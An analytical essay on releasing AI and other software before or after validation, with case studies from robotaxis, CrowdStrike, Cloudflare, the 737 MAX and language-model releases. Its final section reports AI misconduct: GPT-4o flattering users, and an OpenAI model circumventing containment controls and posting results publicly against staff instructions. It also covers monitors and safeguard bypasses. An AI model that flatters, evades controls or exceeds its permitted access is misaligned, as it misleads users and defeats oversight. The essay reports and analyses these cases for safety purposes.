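On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and said nobody was hurt. The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause the next day, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

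That explanation is too vague to show what the defect was. So many cars stopping on one evening suggests a fault in something they shared, such as a central server, a communications link or a software update, but the public reports do not identify which. Unlike the blackout, the Wuhan stoppage had no reported trigger outside the company.

The first cars to stop therefore gave no useful warning for the others. Months of good service had given little warning either, as with the blackout. If the shared part fails once every three years on average, the chance of a stoppage in six months of service is only 15 per cent, however many trips the cars complete.

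A car that stops when it loses contact or detects an internal fault follows the common safety principle of falling back on the least dangerous state available. This usually works on a quiet street, but it can be dangerous on an elevated road in traffic, where some of the Wuhan cars stopped. A hundred cars stopping in one evening can also block the routes that police and recovery crews need. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe fallback should have a minimum standard. Smith suggests that a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than companies claim.

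The harm was mild in both cities. If the San Francisco blackout had coincided with an earthquake or a large fire, the same number of stationary cars might have delayed ambulances and led to deaths. The fleets are also growing. Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that Waymo planned to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars.

### The crash record

Despite these problems, Waymo has a good crash record. The company estimates that over its 270 million driverless miles it had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune. It puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent, according to Rivers, but that figure is based on fewer crashes because serious ones are rarer.

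Comparisons of this kind set crashes per mile driven against an estimated rate for human drivers. If human drivers on similar roads had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and a reduction of 82 per cent would leave about 194. Chance would typically move that count up or down by about 14, so it cannot explain much of the difference.

The human rate is harder to estimate. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, and people also drive on roads and in weather that robotaxis avoid. Restrictions like the one Waymo imposed after the flood can lower a fleet's crash rate without improving the software, which skews the comparison unless the human figure leaves out the same conditions. But even if the human rate in the example were really three per million miles, the reduction would still be about 76 per cent. The human rate would have to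 be overstated more than fivefold for the advantage to vanish. Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for outside researchers to check it, though they seem unlikely to find an error of that size.

If each car drove 100 miles a day while it had the school-bus defect, the fleet covered about 17.5 million miles. By the numbers above, it had about 57 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Taking every car off the road until the repair was ready would have given up that benefit to prevent failures that caused no collisions. RAND's case for early release has the same form, but here the benefit is measured from real driving.

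Still, passing a stopped school bus could kill a child, and most injury crashes are far less serious than that. Waymo could also have kept most of the benefit by restricting the cars around school hours, since nearly all the miles had nothing to do with school buses. The crash record is a good reason not to withdraw the whole fleet over such a defect, but it does little to justify leaving the defective behaviour in place for 56 days.

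Crash statistics also leave out nearly all of these events. The 12 school-bus citations, the 24 freeway events in the two recalls and the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan would not count as injury crashes. Near misses like these matter because the next one could be a collision. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

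### Recall and approval before sale

US federal law relies on a form of deploy-and-fix. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator afterwards tests vehicles, investigates reports and, if necessary, orders a recall. No federal safety law specifically covers driverless cars, and the latest bill to create one was still a draft in May 2026, according to Gioino. In its filings on school buses, floods and work zones, Waymo names no federal standard that the cars broke. It treats each failure as a safety defect, which a company or regulator usually identifies only after something has gone wrong.

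Waymo often files a recall after it has made the repair, as it did with the towed pickup. It filed the school-bus recall 23 days after the last car received the update, and the recall over chains and gates 137 days after. Such recalls do little to speed up the repair, but they put a chronology on the public record. Waymo had disclosed no details of the construction-zone events when it suspended freeway driving in May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. The June filing supplied them, and other robotaxi companies could then check their own software for the same weakness. Smith argues that Waymo should explain such incidents much more openly, including what it does not yet know.

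In the European Union and many other places, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. This is closer to validate-first, but it would not have caught every failure described here. The school-bus defect arrived in a software release, months or years after an authority would have approved the original car. To catch it, the authority would have had to examine that release and test the new predictions together with the feature for priority vehicles. Examining every release would also delay repairs, although an authority could let companies restrict their cars immediately and ask for evidence only before they lift the restriction.

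In practice the US system is mixed, because states can require permits for driverless cars. California used its permit system to ban Waymo's cars from freeways. Its Department of Motor Vehicles did not have to identify the software fault or wait for a federal recall, and the cars could still drive on other streets.

A few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, China's government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Gioino. Robotaxi companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension covered the whole industry, although only Baidu's cars had stopped. That makes sense if other fleets may depend on similar shared systems, but it also penalises any company whose systems are sound. China's existing permits had not prevented the stoppage. Suspending new ones does not repair the cars already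 on the road, but it limits how many more could stop together while investigators look for the cause.

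## Accident reports from computing and aviation

Public accounts of the Wuhan stoppage do not identify the defect, but investigators in computing and aviation often trace a failure to one line of code or one sensor. That makes it much easier to see why the checks missed the fault and what slowed the repair. Most of the software in these cases isn't AI, but it runs as many identical copies, and its makers also had to decide how quickly to release changes and when to stop.

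### A missing twenty-first value

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, GeekWire reported, but many of them ran critical services, and airlines were still recovering the next day. CrowdStrike's program, which it calls a sensor, watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

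CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller "content" updates, which CrowdStrike regarded as data rather than code, described new kinds of attack for the sensor to look for and did not go through these stages.

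CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a sensor version released that February. The definition of a new type of check listed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as every content update accepted any value for the 21st. One of the updates on 19 July required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read a 21st item, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

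CrowdStrike had tested the new check, but all 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st item. So did the first four content updates, which CrowdStrike released in March and April without trouble. A separate program validated each update before release, but it relied on the same faulty definition and assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. It therefore shared the mistake it was supposed to catch, much like a language model grading the work of a similar model. Nearly five months of use on a huge number of machines had not exposed the error, because no update had used the 21st value.

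### When the repair cannot get through

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that came online after that were safe. But a computer that had already crashed often couldn't receive the corrected file, because the sensor starts early in Windows start-up and could crash the computer again before the file arrived. Somebody then had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file.

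A single repair could therefore no longer reach every copy. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers by hand would take about 2.1 million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of sensors online was about 99 per cent of what it had been the week before the update, a difference within the normal variation.

An AI company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually replace the model even if every copy fails. Recovery is less certain for cars, robots and programs on customers' computers, where a bad update can break the part that receives updates. A small, separate program that can restore the last working version would help, provided the company rarely changes that program.

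After the crash, CrowdStrike added a check on the length of the list and began testing every field with specific values. It also started releasing content updates in stages, watching each group of machines before moving to the next, and let customers choose when and where to install them. The faulty update crashed machines so quickly that even a short first stage would have exposed it. If that stage had contained 1 per cent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

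Content updates exist to keep up with attackers, so staging them delays protection, most of all for customers in the last stage. Whether a few hours' delay matters depends on how many attacks would succeed in that time, and those are much harder to count than crashed computers.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic stopped, and visitors saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file used by a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine in the network. After a change to the database's permissions, the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates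 pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software failed when it read the file.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this did not limit the damage, because whenever the query ran on an updated part of the database, the bad file went to the whole network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. Some runs still produced a good file, so the network recovered for a few minutes and then failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down at the same time by coincidence.

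The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Engineers settled on the file as the cause at 13:37. They stopped distributing it at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Finding the cause took more than two thirds of the three hours, and faster detection would have saved three minutes at most.

The failure also kept people from using the tools they needed to deal with it. Customers log in to Cloudflare's control panel through Turnstile, its service for telling people from bots. Turnstile had failed too, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not change their settings during the outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in this outage and the next one, the company's security systems blocked staff from repair tools, and some internal systems had gone down with the network. After the main repair,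 a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel again, much as requests from robotaxis had overwhelmed Waymo's staff in the San Francisco blackout.

The second outage came 17 days later, on 5 December, while Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released the main change gradually. An internal testing tool proved incompatible with that change, so engineers turned the tool off through a different system, which reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this off switch had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule before. Using it this time exposed a bug that was many years old. Sites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic failed for 25 minutes.

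An emergency stop is also software and can have its own defects. A developer that plans to rely on one needs to test it on every kind of component it might have to stop, preferably on a few machines first.

Cloudflare happened to be running both an old and a new version of its traffic software. In November the bad file affected both. The new version returned errors, and the old one scored every request as a likely bot, which led some websites to turn away real visitors. In December only the old version failed, because the new one is written in a programming language that prevents that type of error. Diversity therefore helped much more against December's shared trigger than November's, as the experiments on separately written programs would suggest.

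### Keeping failures small

Cloudflare corrected the November fault within hours, but a configuration change could still reach every machine at once. The company had planned to fix this and believed the fix would have helped in December, but it had not finished the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes global configuration errors as a frequent cause of large outages. CrowdStrike's similar crash had happened more than a year earlier.

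By May 2026 Cloudflare had moved most configuration changes to gradual release, with automatic rollback if errors rise. If the software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it can let traffic through without the extra check. Cloudflare has also begun to split its network into separate groups of copies that serve different customers. In one of its main systems, customers on free plans receive changes first, so paying customers are protected partly because free customers may meet faults before them. Staff have backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in a drill in April.

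Cloudflare says the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible for faults that appear immediately, but a defect triggered only by a rare outside event would still pass through every stage, as the formulas for staged rollout imply. Some systems can also tolerate a failed component better than others. A website can run for an hour without bot scores, but a robotaxi can't drive safely without detecting obstacles.

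### The certified defect in the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators practise validate-first more strictly than almost anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. Even so, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

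Every MAX had the same defect in its flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines in a different position, and Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS could act on one alone. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight.

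According to the FAA (2020), pilots could counter the movement with a switch on the controls, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each push moved part of the tail by a fixed amount, no matter how far it had already moved. After several pushes, pilots could no longer raise the nose with the control column alone.

This went undetected in certification partly because Boeing's analysis relied on pilots as the backup. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, draws on a presentation Boeing gave the FAA after the first crash. Boeing had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but left it out of its main failure analysis. It had changed MCAS during flight testing without repeating that analysis, and had judged that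 repeated activations would be no worse than one.

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and react to this kind of failure within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. House investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval, so pilots were expected to correct the failures of a system they did not know existed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, The Columbian reported. Boeing and the FAA still concluded that the certification had followed the rules.

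### The estimate after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the nose kept moving down. It also told Boeing to correct the software. On 3 December 2018 FAA engineers estimated the risk of leaving the software as it was. Their method, which the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes, multiplies three quantities:

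Fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × chance that an occurrence turns out unsafe × severity.

For the MAX, the calculation estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian. A result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue a directive. The calculation assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of about 30 years and one crew in 100 failing to respond properly. This implied about 1,500 false activations, and that pilots would survive nearly all of them.

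The FAA let the MAX keep flying and expected a correction by July 2019. That decision depends on the risk before the repair is ready, so the lifetime total of 15.4 crashes is of limited use. The FAA's method has separate measures for the next 90 days and for the repair period, which can be roughly approximated from the lifetime total. If 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would be one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 to 387 aircraft and flew for about 113 aircraft-years. The chance of a crash in that time would then be about 1.2 per cent, or perhaps twice that allowing for the years the fleet would take to reach full size. A regulator could find that tolerable for a few months.

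The record by then suggested a much higher risk. If the fleet had grown steadily since May 2017, it had flown only about 170 aircraft-years when the Lion Air plane crashed. One crash in 170 aircraft-years is 55 times the FAA's rate. At that higher rate, the chance of another crash in the next 113 aircraft-years would be 49 per cent. One event is a poor basis for a rate, and the directive should have reduced the danger. But to rely on the lower figure, the FAA had to believe that the first crash was extraordinarily bad luck or that its directive had made pilots far more likely to recover.

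The figure of one crew in 100 had little data behind it. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he chose the same number for a different analysis after FAA pilots gave hugely varying estimates. If one crew in ten failed to respond, the forecast would be 154 crashes, and the risk of a crash between the two accidents would be about 11 per cent. The National Academies' panel recommended that the FAA account for this sort of uncertainty. FAA managers declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel.

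### Flying on while Boeing prepared a fix

An FAA spokesperson said it had been clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed, but that such analyses tend to overstate risk, according to The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes* (2019). Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House investigators that pilots are part of the system and regulators rely on them in many other situations. Both points have some merit. Airlines would have few aircraft left if regulators grounded every type with a known fault, and the National Academies note that only an aircraft out of service is completely safe.

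Still, this fault was serious even by the FAA's estimate. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years would be about 36 crashes per billion flight hours, while the design target was fewer than one.

The decision also depended on a quick repair. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the correction would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The second crash came 15 weeks later. The FAA did not clear the MAX to return until 18 November 2020, almost two years after that forecast. Much of the delay came from the wider review after the second crash, which found other problems to correct, so the original software change might have been ready much sooner. But the delay suggests that neither Boeing nor the FAA knew how much was wrong when the official made that forecast.

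Between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. Pausing deliveries would have kept the fleet at 240 and cut the aircraft-years flown in that period by about a quarter, without grounding any aircraft.

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. According to the inspector general's review, quoted by Phelps in *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the first flight data from Ethiopia was not detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air accident, and some early information suggested that MCAS might not be involved. The FAA acted once satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link. In effect, it let the aircraft fly until it had evidence that they were dangerous, when requiring evidence that they were safe would have grounded them on the first day. The FAA has no set threshold for grounding a fleet, and the National Academies think it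 should not have one. The inspector general recommended that the agency at least document how it makes such decisions, HSToday reports.

The first MAX failure killed 189 people, and nobody could regard another like it as an acceptable way to learn. In most other respects, the MAX should have been a favourable case for deploy-and-fix. Its triggers were independent, since a faulty sensor on one aircraft did not affect the others. The first failure was impossible to overlook, and an aircraft on the ground is safe.

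### Six thousand Airbuses

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down on a flight from Mexico, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers. On 28 November, Airbus and regulators told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before they carried passengers again. Most needed only a return to the previous software version, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Three days later, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

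This response was much more cautious than the one after the Lion Air crash, even though the event had killed nobody. But the decision was also easier, because Airbus had an earlier version to go back to. MCAS had been part of the MAX from the start, and grounding the MAX in November 2018 would have meant months without the aircraft.

The A320s also kept flying for 29 days after one unexplained dive while Airbus looked for the cause. If all 6,000 were in service, that was about 174,000 aircraft-days, roughly four times as many as the MAX fleet flew between its two crashes. Airbus may have been lucky that no second dive followed. Solar radiation is also more likely than a faulty sensor to affect many aircraft at once, because a strong solar storm can reach them in the same few hours.

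### Warning time and response time

| Case | Copies exposed | Earlier warning | Response time | Could the copies stop safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers crashed | None | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to restore computers | No, stopping was the harm |
| Cloudflare, November | The whole network | None | About 3 hours | No, but they could have used the old file |
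| Cloudflare, December | Servers for 28% of traffic | A similar outage 17 days before | 25 minutes | No, but engineers could reverse the change |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 387 aircraft by March 2019 | A crash 132 days before the second | 135 days to ground the fleet | Yes, after landing |
| Airbus A320 | About 6,000 aircraft | One dive with injuries | 29 days to the order | Yes, after landing |

Responses were quickest in the computing cases but helped least there. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, during which an average of 109,000 computers crashed per minute. The FAA had more than four months between the first 737 MAX crash and the second, but it didn't ground the fleet until three days after the second.

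The last column matters just as much for AI systems. A developer can often stop a robot or a car between jobs, as an airline does with an aircraft. If many customers depend on a language model at every moment, as they do on Cloudflare, the safe option is to go back to a working version. The developer has to keep that version ready and be sure it doesn't have the same defect.

### Defects that leave no report

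Accident reports cover only the defects that got past a company's checks. Suppose one company makes 1,000 faulty changes and catches 999 of them during staged rollout, while another makes ten and catches nine. Each has one public outage and publishes one report, and the reports may look similar even though the second company misses one fault in ten, a hundred times the first company's rate. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of a single system in one week in spring 2026, and if it had quietly reversed two of them, outsiders would probably never have known.

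For the same reason, nobody can use these cases to estimate how often deploy-and-fix works. The strategy succeeds when a few customers encounter a fault and an engineer corrects it the same afternoon, but such incidents leave almost no public record. The same is true of defects that testers find before release, which would count in favour of validate-first.

The investigators also have interests. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare investigated themselves, and when they say a new safeguard would have prevented the accident, they are judging it against a fault they already understand. One party's staff wrote the House report, and they are openly angry with Boeing and the FAA, though they quote both organizations' internal documents at length.

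Aviation partly makes up for the missing reports by collecting data on faults and near misses as well as accidents. The FAA and the industry run an American programme that draws on 104 sources, including flight recorders and voluntary crew reports. However, it lacks worldwide data, and both MAX crashes happened outside the United States. The National Academies also found that FAA engineers can wait months for data they request, and the two crashes were just over four months apart.

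## Faulty updates and limited releases of language models

A chatbot that has become too agreeable is harder to notice than a crashed computer, because it still answers every question and many users may like it better. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

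### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

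A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

0.6(1−w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1−w) + 0.4w,

which means when w is above about 29 per cent. If one change gives user ratings a weight of 15 per cent and another adds 15 points more, neither is enough alone, but together they tip the balance. OpenAI's early assessment was similar: each change had looked beneficial individually. Waymo's school-bus defect also came from combining parts that had worked separately.

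OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

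A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the new version. OpenAI used user ratings in both the training and the test, so an answer that won approval in one would tend to win it in the other. CrowdStrike's validation program had a similar weakness because it relied on the same faulty definition as the update it was checking.

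The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but the release had reached all users in about one, so OpenAI understood the problem too late to protect anyone by stopping the release early.

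The public noticed what the test users had not, possibly because a wide release leads more people to complain in their own words. If one user in 100,000 complained, a test with 100,000 users would produce one complaint, and a release to 500 million would produce 5,000. A developer could learn much the same from the small group by asking its members how the model had changed. OpenAI has since proposed an optional "alpha" phase to collect this kind of direct feedback.

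### Harms that users like

Discovery took only three days, partly because the change was sudden and strong, and users could compare the new version with the one they had used a week earlier. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering in each of ten updates, perhaps nobody would have complained about any of them. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so earlier versions may have had a milder form of the fault that users never reported in large numbers.

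A rollback also can't undo decisions people have already made on the model's advice. Suppose 300 million people used the flattering version and one in 100,000 made a serious decision they would otherwise have avoided. That would be 3,000 people, and most would have had no reason to complain at the time, because the advice was what they wanted to hear.

Harms that develop slowly are even harder to detect. Suppose an agreeable new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who develop a serious mental-health problem within a year from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. With 500 million users, that is 500,000 more people, but none of them could tell whether the chatbot was responsible. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the company would need to give the new version to about 160,000 randomly chosen people, keep as many on the old one, and follow both groups for a year. A company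 of this size could afford that, but the result would come late, given that OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about its first year.

OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with behaviour that pleases people at first and annoys them later, but it does less about a chatbot that somebody happily agrees with for years. The company also adopted validate-first for sycophancy, a fault it had learned about through deploy-and-fix, by adding tests for it to the release process and deciding to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release.

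OpenAI concluded that tests won't catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems. That seems right, but the expert testers had noticed something before release, and acting on their doubts would only have meant a delay.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI caught the problems with its long-running model much earlier, while only some of its own staff were using it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around controls meant to contain it. Safeguards that judged one action at a time were not enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

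Long tasks also give a model more chances to fail. If each action has a one-in-1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, a task of ten actions has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one serious error, and a task of 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance. A model could therefore do well on short tests and still fail in most long sessions.

During the pause, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, because it had found that models got worse at this as a task went on. The monitor it added for whole sessions could pause the work and alert the user, who decided whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity. This result is encouraging, but the evidence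 is limited because OpenAI gave no counts and had built the safeguards after studying these same failures. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access.

This evidence comes from a small release, and the same monitoring would work less well in a wide one because of false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. In 1,000 sessions by staff, it would raise about ten false alarms, which people could easily check. In a million sessions, it would raise about 10,000. If only one session in 10,000 were bad, about one alarm in 100 would be real, and users might get used to dismissing alarms. OpenAI was still adjusting its monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions after it restored access.

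Even the small release was not completely reversible. The model once posted a result on a public website, although staff had told it to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI removed the post quickly, but outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was harmless, a better way to train a small language model. Still, to limit a release, a developer has to limit what the model can access as well as how many people use it.

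Internal use doesn't guarantee early discovery either. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes a problem in OpenAI's model training that lasted for months and was discovered only after an incident that affected another company.

### Anthropic's limited releases

A developer can also release a model to selected outsiders before the public gets it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because it thought the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. About 50 organisations received it through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

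By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the slow part. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The software's maintainers would have to fix about 55 flaws a day to repair 10,000 in six months, while the partners kept finding more.

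Each partner added to a limited release also gives attackers another possible way to reach the model. If every partner had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker in, the overall annual chance would be about 5 per cent with 50 partners and 18 per cent with 200. Anthropic required partners to meet security standards and presumably thought the repairs were worth this risk.

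Anthropic could learn from Glasswing what the model could do for defenders, but much less about whether safeguards would hold against the public, because it had chosen partners who had no wish to attack anyone. On 2 June the company wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months had passed since Anthropic judged existing safeguards insufficient. The seven days between the two announcements are harder to explain. Testing was already under way, so the safeguards may have been nearly finished, but an outsider reading both statements could not tell what evidence Anthropic had based its decision on.

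Fable 5 refused some risky requests and passed others to a weaker model, and it told the user when it did so. Anthropic also kept business customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Before the launch, government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, but none found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities.

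Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. To comply, Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the order was prompted by a reported way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order and access began to return on 1 July.

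If Anthropic's description is accurate, switching off the model for 19 days was an excessive response to the bypass itself, though the government may have known more than it disclosed. The order showed that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, and customers could switch to Anthropic's other models.

### The November pause

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier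 model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Separately, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model follows human intentions and values. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

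The pause on general release is the clearest case of validate-first among these decisions. It also suggests that safeguards Anthropic considered good enough in June were inadequate for stronger models a few months later. The thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 are therefore weak evidence about its successors, just as miles driven on old software are weak evidence about a new version.

Amodei had argued for a slower pace since September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for "risk prevention" to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on using AI to build more capable AI, and slower development generally. Under the limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger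 model to help improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

Critics consider this far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the true delay is probably slightly longer. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposal to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h near a cliff in thick fog, when the driver ought to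 stop.

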